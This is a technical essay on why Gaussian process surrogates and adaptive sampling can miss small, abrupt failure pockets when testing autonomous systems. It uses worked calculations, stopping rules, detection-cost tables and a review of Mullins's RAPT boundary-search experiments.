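*Maximum likelihood* means choosing the settings that make the observed scores most probable. When all those scores are passing and vary smoothly, it makes an overconfident model even more overconfident.

Karvonen and Oates (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, work out what happens when every score differs from the assumed mean by the same amount. With noise-free scores, maximum likelihood comes down to minimising

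yᵀK⁻¹y + log det K

where y now holds the differences between the scores and the assumed mean. The first term measures how badly the model fits the scores. The second penalises flexible models.

Two tests are enough to see the mechanism. Set σ to 1, let ρ be the correlation between the tests, and let both scores be c above the mean. The quantity to minimise is then

2c²/(1 + ρ) + log(1 − ρ²)

A longer length scale pushes ρ, the correlation between the two scores, toward 1. If both scores equal c, the fit term approaches c² while the logarithm falls without limit, so the length scale that minimizes their sum is infinite. If the scores differ by d, the fit term gains d²/(2(1 − ρ)), which grows faster than the logarithm falls, so the best length scale is finite.

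Karvonen and Oates prove this for two or more tests with Matérn kernels, and in one dimension for a class of infinitely smooth kernels that includes the squared exponential. With an infinite length scale, the GP predicts the same score everywhere with zero standard deviation, so two passing runs with identical scores would be enough for it to predict with complete certainty that every scenario is safe.

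The worked example is a special case, because its scores equal the assumed mean exactly. For a given correlation kernel, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the signal variance, as given by Wang (2020), in *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function*, is

σ̂² = yᵀR⁻¹y / n

where R is the table of correlations between the n tests. If every entry of y is zero, so is σ̂², whichever kernel supplies R. The exponential kernel's 0.49 therefore survives only as long as the tester fixes σ by hand. Wang also proves that intervals built on this estimate are unreliable even for smooth functions that the kernel can represent well.

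Scores are usually not exactly constant across a whole mission, but they are more likely to be constant along a single parameter. Karvonen and Oates study this case for GPs with a separate length scale and Matérn-type kernel for each parameter. They show that if the tests form a grid, the scores don't vary along one parameter, and the other length scales are held fixed, then the fitted length scale for that parameter is infinite. The model then ignores the parameter, which testers normally welcome as a way to discard inputs that don't matter.

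A Gaussian process fit can discard a parameter that never changed the score in testing, which is dangerous when a failure needs several conditions at once. On the Airbus in the Qantas accident, the delay between two sensor spikes mattered only if the second spike was present when the 1.2-second memory ended. If a grid of delays missed that window, every test would return the same passing score, and the fit would discard the one parameter that separates a harmless fault from a dive.

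Scores that vary only slightly cause a milder version of the same problem. If all the deviations from the mean shrink to a tenth of their size, so do the fitted σ and every predicted standard deviation. No one has proved how long the length scale becomes in this case, and Karvonen and Oates say their method isn't precise enough to do so. A small calculation shows roughly how strongly constant scores favor a longer length scale. If eleven tests 0.1 apart all score exactly the assumed mean, with σ held at 1 and the squared-exponential kernel, their scores are about 80 million times more probable under a length scale of 0.2 than under 0.05. Yet the shorter length scale would have left a standard deviation of about 0.6 between the tests.

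Several obvious fixes fail. *Leave-one-out cross-validation* predicts each score from all the others and chooses the settings that predict best, but with constant scores it also chooses an infinite length scale. Estimating the mean from the data doesn't help either. Adding a noise term keeps the standard deviation above zero, but the GP no longer reproduces noise-free scores exactly, and its uncertainty may still be far too small. With eleven tests, σ = 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and an infinite length scale, the formula from Karvonen and Oates gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 everywhere.

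Another option is to put a probability distribution on the length scale before testing, so that extreme values count against the fit. This keeps the estimate finite, but Karvonen and Oates object that the choice of distribution then largely determines the answer. The objection is fair, but it may not rule out this approach for a tester, because someone who has read the control code may have good reason to say that behaviour can change within a few metres.

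One can also average over many plausible settings instead of using only the best one. Takhtaganov and Müller (2018) do this in *Adaptive Gaussian process surrogates for Bayesian inference* because a single fitted value is known to understate the true prediction error, and because quite different settings can explain the data about equally well when there are few tests. Averaging tends to give wider error bars. How much wider depends on how much weight short length scales keep. In the eleven-test calculation, a length scale of 0.05 keeps almost none unless the tester's initial distribution strongly favours it.

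### Why no continuous prediction can follow a jump

More tests would eventually land in the pocket, but the GP would still get the score wrong at its edge. Any continuous prediction will be off by at least J/2 somewhere near a jump of height J, however many tests it is fitted to.

Suppose the score f jumps at a point x₀, approaching a from the left and b from the right, with |a − b| = J. At x₀ itself the score is one of those two values. Let g be any continuous prediction. Just to the left of x₀ the error is close to |g(x₀) − a|, and just to the right it is close to |g(x₀) − b|. By the triangle inequality,

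|g(x₀) − a| + |g(x₀) − b| ≥ |a − b| = J

so at least one of the two errors is J/2 or more. If one is larger than J/2, the prediction misses by more than J/2 at points close to x₀ on that side. If both equal J/2, the prediction misses by exactly that much at x₀. With more than one parameter, the same argument applies along any line that crosses the jump.

Every GP with a continuous mean and a continuous kernel, including the exponential kernel, makes continuous predictions, because its prediction is the mean plus a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the tests. If the score drops from +8 m to −10 m when an obstacle moves one step, some prediction near the boundary must therefore be wrong by at least 9 m, half the size of the drop.

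The bound does not determine how wide the badly predicted strip is, and extra tests near the jump can make it as narrow as the tester likes. The bound also concerns the size of the score rather than its sign. A continuous curve that crosses zero exactly at the jump separates passes from failures correctly, even though it gets the margins wrong. That is enough for a tester who only wants to locate a boundary that the tests have already bracketed.

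With its settings fixed, a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel of length scale ℓ has a standard deviation of roughly h²/(4√2 ℓ²) midway between two tests a small distance h apart. Halving the spacing in the worked example cuts this from 0.044 to 0.011. The worst error near the jump stays at or above half the jump's height, J/2, so each round of tests makes the model more overconfident there.

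### What happens once a test lands in a failure

Once a test lands on the failing side, the Gaussian process has to pass through two very different scores a short distance apart, which also causes errors in the opposite direction.

Near an abrupt failure, a Gaussian process can *overshoot*, predicting that untested scenarios are safer than any the tester has run. Suppose four tests 0.1 apart score +1, +1, −1 and −1, the assumed mean is 0, and the kernel is squared exponential with ℓ = 0.2. A function this smooth can't stay flat at +1 and then suddenly turn downward, so it has to rise first to fall steeply enough between the middle two tests. Midway between the two passing tests, the prediction reaches 1.43, with a stated standard deviation of 0.011. If the true score there is also +1, the prediction is about 40 standard deviations too high.

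*Computer emulation with non-stationary Gaussian processes* (2013) shows a similar distortion using ten equally spaced tests of a function that steps from 0 to 1. The stationary GP bends away from the function's flat parts near the step, while models that let the smoothness vary bend less or not at all.

Refitting the settings may reduce the overshoot, because a shorter length scale lets the curve turn more quickly, but the same length scale applies everywhere. *Blind hierarchical deconvolution* (2020), which reconstructs signals with sharp edges, states that a stationary model overfits when its length scale is too short and smooths away the edges when it is too long. In *Hierarchical Non-Stationary Temporal Gaussian Processes With L¹-Regularization* (2021), fitting an ordinary GP to a signal with jumps gave a small length scale and a small signal scale, and the prediction followed the measurement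 noise where the signal was flat. Kernels with a varying length scale, such as the one in *Emulating computer models with step-discontinuous outputs using Gaussian processes* (2019), are meant to avoid this trade-off.

A single failing test in a narrow pocket can change the fitted length scale drastically. The eleven earlier tests all scored exactly the assumed mean of +1, which favored a longer length scale. If a twelfth test at the midpoint of a central gap scores −1, the twelve scores together are more than 10¹⁵ times more probable under a length scale close to zero than under 0.2, even when the fit can also adjust σ. The best fit is then the shortest length scale the software allows.

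With a length scale near zero, a test result doesn't affect predictions for neighbouring scenarios. The GP predicts +1 for every untested scenario, including those right beside the failure already found. The fitted σ is 2/√12, or about 0.58, so the GP gives each untested scenario about a 4% chance of failure. This adds the uncertainty that was missing from the pocket, but it adds the same uncertainty to the rest of the line, including stretches where the score never changes.

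Fixing the length scale at 0.2 doesn't avoid the problem, because σ then has to be much larger to fit the unexpected score. With only the two neighbours and the test in the pocket, σ̂ is 26, even though every score is within 2 of the mean.

Crespo, Kenny and Giesy report the same kind of spillover in *A Comparison of Metamodeling Techniques via Numerical Experiments*. In one of their experiments at NASA's Langley Research Center, the output varied much more in one part of the range than in another. The most variable part set the width of the GP's error bars throughout the tested range, which made them far too wide in the less variable part. They add that a single outlier can do this too, and that the effect grows in proportion to the outlier's size. They suggest removing outliers before fitting. That may be sensible for noisy measurements, but in a search for failures the outlier is often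 the result the tester was looking for.

A real failure region may contain several tests, in which case the length scale does not have to collapse. How much it shortens depends on how much of the data lies near the jump. The result is a compromise, so the model's uncertainty will be wrong either near the jump or away from it.

### When the first sample is deceptive

So far the tests have missed the pocket because it is small, but tests in unlucky places can also miss large variations. *An informational approach to the global optimization of expensive-to-evaluate functions* repeats an example from the optimisation researcher Donald Jones, who sampled a sine wave at intervals of exactly one period. Every test returned the same value, so the GP predicted a flat line with a small stated error.

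Tides, for example, repeat about every 12.4 hours in many places. Missions started at that interval would meet nearly the same current each time, so the start time would appear not to matter. Spacing the tests irregularly makes such a coincidence unlikely.

An initial batch of random runs is unlikely to find a small pocket of failures. If a failure needs three independent conditions and occurs in one scenario in 8,000, 180 random runs would miss it about 98% of the time, so the first sample will usually be misleading about failures this rare.

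The search can fail even when the function is smooth. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, studied *expected improvement*, a popular acquisition function that rates each candidate by how much it is expected to beat the lowest score so far. With fixed settings, and for functions that suit the kernel, the search converges on the minimum. If it estimates the settings from the data in the standard way, it may never find the minimum of some smooth functions. The early scores can make the function appear to vary much less than it does, and with settings fitted to those scores, the search is unlikely to run the tests that would reveal the mistake.

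### A wrong model or too few tests?

Overconfidence about a pocket combines two problems that need different remedies. One is a lack of tests. Two functions that differ only by a pocket in an untested gap give identical scores at every test, so no method that learns only from those scores can tell them apart. *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) cites the general result that a search can be sure of finding the optimum of every continuous function only if its tests eventually come arbitrarily close to every point.

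The other problem is *misspecification*, a mismatch between what the model assumes and the function it is fitted to, which can occur even with plenty of data. Flowers, Franck and colleagues (2025) write in *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* that GPs generally give accurate predictions and well-calibrated uncertainty, but that the usual stationary version is ill-suited to outputs with sudden jumps.

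Suppose a line has 100 gaps between tests, and the tester knows that one of them, chosen at random, contains a pocket scoring −1 at its midpoint. A perfect model would give each midpoint a 99% chance of +1 and a 1% chance of −1, a distribution with a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.2. No bell curve has that shape, and the squared-exponential figure of one in 10¹¹³ is too low by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. But even the perfect model gives every gap the same chance of containing the pocket, so the tester would still need about 50 tests on average to find it.

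*Kriging via variably scaled kernels* (2026) compares two GPs on a function that jumps at 0.5. Both use the same six evenly spaced tests, length scale and signal scale, but one has an ordinary Matérn kernel and the other has the location of the jump built into its kernel. Their overall accuracy was similar, but the second GP's uncertainty was larger, especially near the jump. This shows that the ordinary kernel was responsible for some of the missing uncertainty, and that a better model can fix that part. However, building the better kernel required knowing in advance where the jump was, and a tester looking for unknown pockets of failure doesn't have that information.

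A tester can sometimes detect a bad kernel by leaving out one test at a time, predicting its score from the others and comparing the error with the GP's stated standard deviation. In the step-function experiment in *Computer emulation with non-stationary Gaussian processes*, the errors did not match the stationary GP's standard deviations, but the tests in that experiment lay on both sides of the step. When all the tests lie on the passing side and have the same score, the GP predicts every omitted score correctly, so the check finds no problem even if there is a pocket of failures between the tests.

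## What does the false confidence do to the search?

A search compares candidates with one another, so underestimating every standard deviation by the same factor does little harm in itself. It does harm when an acquisition function weighs the standard deviation against the predicted score, or when a tester uses the standard deviation to decide that the search is finished.

In the pocket halfway between two passing tests, the predicted score is +1. The standard deviation is 0.044 with the squared-exponential (smooth) kernel and 0.49 with the exponential (rough) kernel.

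### Searching where the uncertainty is greatest

The simplest acquisition function is the standard deviation itself. On the line of evenly spaced tests, both kernels put the next test in the middle of a gap, even though one kernel's standard deviation is eleven times the other's. As long as the kernel settings stay fixed, the scores don't affect the choice either, so a program could plan every test before the first run. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) describes how a search that runs several simulations at once can use this to choose a batch one scenario at a time, updating the standard deviation after each choice without waiting for results.

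The resulting plan is close to a space-filling design. *Convergence rate of the data-independent P-greedy algorithm in kernel-based approximation* (2016) proves, for a class of kernels, that tests chosen this way end up evenly spread. *Model-based Design for GPs*, another chapter of Gramacy's *Surrogates*, finds that designs built on a GP differ little from Latin hypercubes. So this search reaches the pocket about as soon as an evenly spread plan would, no matter how wrong its error bars are.

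The search can do worse if the program refits the settings, because the rule then doesn't spread tests over a parameter that the fit has discarded.

### Searching near the boundary

An even spread puts many runs where the system passes easily. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, proposed the *straddle* rule to avoid this. It picks the scenario with the highest value of

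1.96·s(x) − |m(x) − t|

where t is the threshold, here zero. The rule favours scenarios that are uncertain and also have a predicted score near the threshold. In the middle of the gap, its value is about −0.91 with the smooth kernel and −0.03 with the rough one. On a known boundary the predicted score equals the threshold, so the value is zero or more.

As long as every test has returned the same passing score, the difference between the kernels doesn't matter, because all the predictions are equal and straddle picks the most uncertain scenario. The difference matters once the search finds its first boundary. With the smooth kernel, a gap between tests must be 0.36 wide before the straddle value at its midpoint reaches zero, compared with 0.107 for the rough kernel. The search leaves narrower gaps untested while it refines the boundary it has already found. On a line, that takes only a few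 tests, but in five dimensions a boundary that crosses the whole space is a four-dimensional surface, and covering it at intervals of a tenth of each range takes about 10,000 tests.

An abrupt pocket of failures also gives the rule nothing to home in on, because, as Betti and colleagues point out, a discontinuous output may never equal the threshold. They replace the GP with a classifier and place new tests along the estimated boundary, but they concede there is no obvious reason their method would find a separate region that the first batch of tests missed.

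*Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) replaces the fixed 1.96 with a random multiplier, the square root of a draw from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Large multipliers favour exploration. With the rough kernel, the multiplier must reach about 2 to bring the midpoint of the gap up to zero, which happens in 13% of draws. With the smooth kernel, it must reach about 23, which happens roughly once in 10¹¹¹ draws.

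Rules that search for low scores have the same weakness. Suppose the lowest score so far is +0.5, somewhere else on the line. With the smooth kernel, expected improvement is about 10³⁰ times as high for a candidate with a predicted score of +0.5 as for the midpoint of the gap, even if both have the same standard deviation. With the rough kernel, the ratio is about 5. Mullins's rule multiplies the steepness of the predicted score by its uncertainty. The prediction is flat in the gap, so the result there is exactly zero with either kernel.

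Some methods reserve some tests for exploration. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) combines three rules: one explores where uncertainty is high, one refines the boundary, and one samples the predicted failure regions. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) add a variance term to a boundary rule and prove that the search keeps exploring even if the GP's assumptions are wrong. Their guarantee holds as the number of tests approaches infinity, so it doesn't bound how many tests the search will need to reach a given pocket.

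There is some evidence that a GP-guided search can cope with abrupt changes. Bryan and colleagues tried several rules on a two-dimensional function with jumps and counted the tests each one needed to classify 99% of the space correctly. Straddle needed about 963, maximum variance 4,306 and random sampling 7,727. A rule that looked only at the uncertainty of the classification had not reached 99% after 10,000 tests, which they attributed to its tendency to stay near the first boundary it finds. Straddle's result is impressive, but their GP assumed a rough function, in which the expected squared difference between two scores grows in proportion to distance, much as it does over short distances with the exponential kernel. A search can also reach 99% accuracy while missing every pocket if the pockets together fill less than 1% of the space.

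### Stopping too soon

A search that neglects the pocket might still reach it eventually, unless the surrogate also determines when the search stops. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013) presents LSE, an algorithm that puts an interval around each predicted score and labels a scenario once the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, allowing for a small tolerance. LSE never revisits a label, and it stops when every scenario on its list has one.

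For a list of 10,000 scenarios, at the hundredth test and with a permitted error of 5%, the formula extends the interval 6.6 standard deviations in each direction. With the smooth kernel, the interval at the midpoint of the gap runs from +0.71 to +1.29, and LSE permanently labels the pocket as passing. With the rough kernel, it runs from −2.3 to +4.3, so LSE leaves the scenario unlabelled.

The proof that LSE's labels are probably right assumes that the true score is a random draw from the GP it uses. The LSE paper calls estimation from few samples without any assumptions "a hopeless endeavor". Elimelech and colleagues observe that in falsification, people often choose them to make the computation easier, not because they know the assumptions hold.

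*Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) surveys simpler stopping rules that engineers use when estimating the chance that a structure will fail. One rule computes U = |m|/s, the number of standard deviations between the predicted score and a threshold of zero, and stops testing when U exceeds 2 at every candidate. According to the model, each candidate then has at most a 2.28% chance of being on the wrong side of the threshold. The survey calls this rule extremely conservative because it often requires tests that a good model doesn't need.

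At the midpoint of the gap, U is about 23 with the smooth kernel and 2.02 with the rough one, so the search can stop even with the more cautious model. But the stopping rule limits the risk only at each scenario, not over the whole space. Eleven tests leave ten gaps, and the rough model implies about a one-in-five chance that at least one of the ten midpoints fails.

Another rule stops the search when the *expected feasibility*, which measures how closely the prediction overlaps the threshold, is below 0.001 everywhere. At the midpoint it is practically zero with the smooth kernel and about 0.18 with the rough one, so here the rough model would keep the search going. But expected feasibility has the same units as the score, so if the tester switched from metres to kilometres, 0.18 would become 0.00018 and the search would stop. *REAK* (2020) objects to both limits because they are arbitrary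 and have no direct connection to the accuracy of the final estimate.

A third family of rules ends the search once the estimated share of failures settles. While the pocket is undiscovered, that estimate is zero after every round, so it counts as settled. The survey warns that such rules may stop early when the first surrogate is very inaccurate, and reports that some researchers wait for up to ten stable rounds. In this case the extra rounds would help only if one of their tests landed in the pocket.

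Acquisition functions also choose only from a list of candidate scenarios. If a failure region fills one scenario in 8,000, a random list of 2,000 candidates has a 78% chance of containing none from that region. If the list contains none and the program never changes it, no acquisition function can choose a scenario in the region.

A method that doesn't use a GP can make the same mistake. The method in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) uses only pass-or-fail results because most surrogate methods break down when the output jumps. It divides the tested part of the space into cells, which are triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with a test at each corner. If all of a cell's corners pass, it classifies the interior as safe. Gerasimov and Vořechovský acknowledge that a small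 failure region may end up enclosed in cells classified as safe.

### Flat scores

Even a search without a surrogate needs scores that differ between inputs. Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, tested a simulated car with an automatic gearbox under the rule that its speed in gear i must exceed 10·i. The rule can't be broken until the car reaches that gear, so the score is infinite until then and drops abruptly to a finite value.

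Ernst and colleagues compared random sampling with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser that shifts its sampling toward the best results so far. Each had 50 trials of up to 300 simulations. For gear 3, both succeeded in every trial, and CMA-ES was faster, averaging 13 simulations against 41. For gear 4, which the car reaches less often, random sampling succeeded in 49 trials and CMA-ES in only 6. They attribute this to the score, which could not guide CMA-ES until it reached the gear by chance, and it rarely did.

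Optimisation still helps when the score shows which direction to search. For another rule on the same car, which combined speed and engine revolutions, CMA-ES had 49 successful trials and random sampling had 2. The score around a failure pocket is finite, but it is as uninformative as in the gear-4 case.

### What detection costs without smoothness

Suppose the tester assumes nothing about smoothness. If a pocket fills a share v of the scenario space, one random test misses it with probability 1 − v, and n independent tests all miss it with probability

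(1 − v)ⁿ

If each independent test has probability v of finding the failure, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − v)^n. For a 95% chance of detection, this must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − v). The numerator is about −3.00 and, for small v, the denominator is approximately −v, so the tester needs about 3/v tests.

If every parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the failure pocket is a cube that spans 0.05 of each range, then with d parameters the pocket's volume v is 0.05 to the power d. A regular grid with 20 values per parameter is certain to hit the cube if the cube's sides line up with the axes.

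| Parameters | Random tests for 95% detection | Tests in a regular grid | Time for the random tests, at one minute each on 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24,000 | 8,000 | 24 minutes |
| 5 | 9.6 million | 3.2 million | about a week |
| 8 | 77 billion | 26 billion | about 146 years |

Under these conditions, no search method can do much better than the grid. Suppose the space is divided into 20ᵈ separate cubes and the pocket is in one of them, chosen at random. As long as every test returns the same passing score, each result rules out one cube without indicating which of the others contains the pocket. After n tests, the chance of having found the pocket is at most n/20ᵈ, so a 95% chance requires testing at least 95% of the cubes, whichever surrogate or acquisition function is used.

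Only real runs count toward these totals. A surrogate can make a million predictions with little computation, but *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) warns that estimating the failure probability by counting predicted failures inherits the surrogate's bias. A million random real runs without a failure would be good evidence that failures fill less than three millionths of the space, but a million surrogate predictions without a failure could still miss a pocket that fills 125 millionths, the share in the three-parameter case.

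### Assumptions that lower the cost

The most useful assumption is that few parameters matter. If a failure depends on only three of eight parameters, it occurs in one scenario in 8,000, and 24,000 random tests are enough even if the tester doesn't know which three. A grid with three values for each of the eight parameters wastes this advantage, because its 6,561 tests contain only 27 different combinations of the three that matter.

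The pocket is also much easier to find if the score dips visibly around it. If the dip fills a surrounding cube three times as wide, the target is 243 times larger in five dimensions, and the number of tests needed falls from 9.6 million to about 40,000. A smooth surrogate relies on this kind of warning.

Knowing where the failure region lies can save even more. Gerasimov and Vořechovský normally assume that a failure region extends outward without limit, so searching the extremes will find it. That assumption suits many structures, which fail when the load is too high, but not the Airbus software, whose dangerous interval had both a lower and an upper limit. Testers can use thresholds in the control code to target such intervals, and they can also search for runs in which the system's outputs change.

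### Are real failure regions this small?

Many real failure regions are long and thin rather than tiny cubes, because the failure depends closely on two or three parameters and hardly at all on the rest. A region that covers 0.05 of the range of each of two parameters and the full range of all the others fills 1/400 of the space in any number of dimensions, and about 1,200 random tests will probably find it. The chance that random sampling finds a region depends only on the region's volume, but whether a grid finds it also depends on its shape and position. A slab 0.04 thick can lie between two layers of a grid with a spacing of 0.05, where every test misses it, though about 75 random tests would find it with 95% probability.

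The benchmarks partly support the reply. Ernst and colleagues believe that many falsification problems have "a significant mass of falsifying inputs", and their success rates for random sampling allow a rough estimate of how much. Random sampling broke the simulated car's gear-4 rule in 49 of 50 trials of up to 300 runs each. Solving 1 − (1 − v)³⁰⁰ = 49/50 gives a failure share v of about 1 in 77. Another rule, which it broke in only 2 of 50 trials, gives about 1 in 7,000. Eight numbers describe each run, so this is about the volume of a cube that spans a third of each number's range. Both shares are far larger than 1 in 26 billion.

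But people choose benchmarks that somebody can solve. In a fuel-control problem from the same study, the permitted error came from a competition that had set it to make failures difficult but possible to find. A problem with one failure in a billion scenarios would look like one with no failures, so nobody would use it to compare search methods.

Failures can be much harder to find in systems that nobody tuned for the purpose. In the collision-avoidance prototype for unmanned aircraft, about one in 21 million random encounters with shrinking vertical separation ended in a collision. By the 3/v rule, a tester would need about 64 million random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

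## How have smooth surrogates performed on discontinuous systems?

The best-documented experiments only partly support the earlier argument that a Gaussian process (GP) should perform poorly on software whose behaviour jumps. In two dimensions, a GP-guided search located sharp boundaries with far fewer runs than evenly spaced tests.

The experiments come from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where Mullins and his team built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help naval test ranges choose field tests for underwater vehicles. RAPT looks for performance boundaries of every kind, whether between finishing the mission and turning back early or between a safe run and a collision. It returns pairs of nearly identical scenarios that end differently, which a tester can compare to work out what changed the vehicle's decision.

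### Two rules for choosing the next test

Mullins tried two acquisition functions. One is the GP rule described earlier, the slope of the prediction times its standard deviation:

|∇m(x)|ᵍ · s(x)ᵛ

The tester sets the powers g and v. The GP had a Matérn kernel, so it assumed less smoothness than a squared-exponential one.

The other rule, *nearest-neighbour density and variance* (NNDV), needs no GP. It takes the k tests closest to a candidate and computes

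V(x)ᵍ · D(x)ᵛ

where V is the variance of their scores and D is their average distance from the candidate. The result is high where the nearest tests disagree and are far away. If the scores are categories, such as pass and fail, V becomes the share of pairs among the neighbours that disagree. With one failure among five neighbours, four of the ten pairs disagree, so V is 0.4.

If all five tests passed, V is zero, so the product is zero no matter how far away the tests are. NNDV therefore drops the GP's smoothness assumptions but still can't guide the search until some results differ. While every result is the same, all candidates tie at zero, and choosing among them amounts to random sampling. Once the search has found a boundary, candidates near it rank above all those in the flat regions.

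NNDV takes much less computation than a GP. The time needed to fit a GP grows with the cube of the number of runs, while the time needed to find nearest neighbours grows only slightly faster than the number of runs. The difference hardly matters for 500 runs, but it rules out an ordinary GP for a million.

### Results where the boundaries were known

Mullins built three artificial functions to measure how much of a boundary each search found. Custom2D has two inputs and a continuous output with peaks, valleys, plateaus and cliffs. Plates2D has two inputs and an output that takes one of five values, with a sharp edge wherever the value changes. Plates3D is a three-input version of Plates2D.

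He compared his two rules with a *Sobol sequence*, a space-filling design, and with *LOLA-Voronoi*, an established adaptive method that favours steep places and large gaps. The table gives his results for the two functions with sharp edges. Precision is the share of runs that landed close to a boundary, and coverage is the share of the boundary region that the runs sampled.

| | Sobol | LOLA-Voronoi | GP search | NNDV |
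|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plates2D, precision after 1,000 runs | 6.4% | 6.6% | 11.6% | 19.2% |
| Plates2D, coverage after 1,000 runs | 31.7% | 39.4% | 48.4% | 59.2% |
| Plates2D, runs to convergence | 1,100 | 960 | 600 | 500 |
| Plates3D, precision after 3,000 runs | 3.5% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| Plates3D, coverage after 3,000 runs | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Plates3D, runs to convergence | 26,200 | not reached | 21,300 | 12,100 |

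Mullins writes that the GP search covered nearly all of the two-dimensional boundaries with fewer than half as many runs as the Sobol design. In his table, however, the GP search took 600 runs to converge, slightly more than half the Sobol design's 1,100, and its coverage was only 48.4% after 1,000 runs. The precision and coverage figures for Custom2D are also almost the same as those for Plates2D, although the functions are quite different, so one set may be a copying error. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but the GP search beats the Sobol design on precision, coverage and convergence for all three functions.

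The GP did well on Plates2D, where nothing is smooth, which counts against any simple claim that smooth surrogates can't handle jumps. The boundaries are long and separate large regions, so even a small first batch has tests on both sides. The rule for choosing tests then places the next ones between them, where the prediction is steep. The GP's unavoidable error at the jump does no harm here, because the search only has to locate the boundary.

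Even so, the GP did worse than the other new rule, NNDV, which had higher precision and coverage on every function and took about a fifth of the GP's computing time in two dimensions and a fifteenth in three. Mullins and colleagues later named NNDV the best-performing version of RAPT's search. LOLA-Voronoi did little better than spreading samples evenly. Mullins's explanation is that it was designed to model the whole function accurately, and finding boundaries doesn't require accuracy on the plateaus.

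NNDV converged in under 1,000 runs with two inputs, but with three it needed more than 10,000 to cover 90% of the boundaries. The other methods had covered about half as much by that point. An increase of roughly this size would be expected, because adding an input also adds a dimension to the boundary.

### Inputs that don't matter

Real missions have many parameters that don't affect the outcome, and these can badly degrade a method that relies on distance. Two tests may match on every parameter that matters and still be far apart because an irrelevant obstacle moved. Mullins added up to ten irrelevant inputs to Plates3D and gave each search 10,000 runs. NNDV's precision fell by about 90%, leaving it no better than the Sobol design. He left out the GP because it was too slow.

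To fix this, he fitted a decision tree to the results so far, used it to estimate how much each input matters, and shrank the distances along the inputs that matter little. With this scaling, precision fell by only about 15%. The scaled version also performed better when he combined four two-input functions into one system with eight inputs and four scores, which is closer to a mission with several rules.

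The scaling has the same weakness as a GP fit that discards a parameter. If an input has never changed an outcome in testing, the scaling shrinks distances along that input to zero, so a new scenario that differs from earlier ones only in that input looks like a repeat.

### Why these results don't measure pockets

A search can cover nearly all of the large boundaries and still miss every failure pocket. Suppose Plates2D, a map that runs from 0 to 1 each way, had a square hole 0.02 wide where the system failed. The hole's edges would add 0.08 to the total boundary length. If the other boundaries totaled 3, a search that found all of them but missed the hole would still score 97% for coverage.

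The size of the first batch also matters a lot. One of Mullins's searches started from 50 runs. Fifty random runs would miss a plate that fills a tenth of the space only 0.5% of the time, but they would miss the small hole 98% of the time. His experiments measure how well a search refines boundaries after easy early discoveries, not what share of small pockets it finds. Measuring that would require planting pockets of known size and counting how many the search hits.

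In two dimensions, precision started to fall once coverage reached 100%. Mullins takes this to mean that the searches had saturated the boundaries and moved on to the rest of the space. This is encouraging because a search that moves on has a chance of reaching a pocket. But two-dimensional boundaries saturate within about 1,000 runs, and no search will ever saturate the boundaries in 18 dimensions.

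### The naval vehicle

For the 18-parameter underwater mission, Mullins compared the Sobol design with the scaled version of NNDV, so RAPT's largest trial provides no evidence about GPs. About 850,000 of the million Sobol runs and 883,000 of the adaptive runs were valid. The rest described impossible missions, such as one with an obstacle on top of the recovery point.

Each run had one of four outcomes, depending on whether the vehicle met its mission goals and whether it stayed safe. The adaptive search spread its runs more evenly among these outcomes than Sobol sampling did. The most common type of boundary between outcomes made up a 20% smaller share of the adaptive search's results, and every other type made up a share at least 50% larger. The adaptive search's runs were also about 10% closer to a boundary on average.

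The trial could not measure precision or coverage because the true boundaries were unknown. The vehicle was also deliberately given poor decision-making so that all four outcomes would be fairly common. This is reasonable for testing a boundary finder, but it makes the trial less informative about rare failures in competent software.

The scenario space is so large that even a million runs sample it coarsely. By Mullins's conversion, a distance of 0.01 in the scaled space can represent 27 minutes of start time or 457 m of obstacle position. The operating area is 3 km across and the smaller obstacles are 50 m to a side, so a failure that depends on placing one of these obstacles to within its own width could easily fall between neighbouring runs.

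The analysis after the search can also miss a pocket of failures. RAPT groups runs with the same outcome by density, and for this mission Mullins set the minimum group size at 20 runs. A failure that only one or two runs hit may not form a group, so a tester who reads only the groups may miss it.

The scenarios RAPT did find were often instructive. In one pair, a change that helped the mission also caused a safety violation. In the first scenario, barriers blocked the vehicle's path, and it eventually stopped trying to get past them and went to its transmission area. In the second, a slightly different transmission window made it leave earlier, so it wasted less fuel at the barriers and had enough to complete the mission. But it then got stuck between the barriers and a forbidden zone, and as its fuel ran low, its safety rules sent it straight through the zone to reach the recovery point.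 A tester would have struggled to guess this chain of decisions in advance.

### What noise does to the search

All of these runs were deterministic. Later tests added randomness, and its effect depended on where it was added. Mullins first blurred the edges of Plates2D, so that either outcome was possible near a boundary. NNDV kept its advantage over the Sobol design until the standard deviation of the blur reached 0.35 of the range. At that point the outcomes overlapped everywhere, leaving little of the boundary to find, and NNDV began to sample like a space-filling design.

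Random errors across the whole space reduced performance more. As the chance of a wrong result rose from 0 to 10%, precision and coverage dropped steeply, because the rule treats any odd result as a sign of a boundary and sends more runs there. NNDV still beat the Sobol design.

In a deterministic simulator, that is the right reaction to a failure pocket, because a single unexpected failure is real. In a noisy simulator, the tester has to repeat runs to distinguish a failure pocket from a chance failure, which is usually practical. Suppose 10,000 safe scenarios each have a 5% chance of a false failure. About 500 will appear to fail. Running each of these twice more takes 1,000 runs, and about one will fail all three times by chance.

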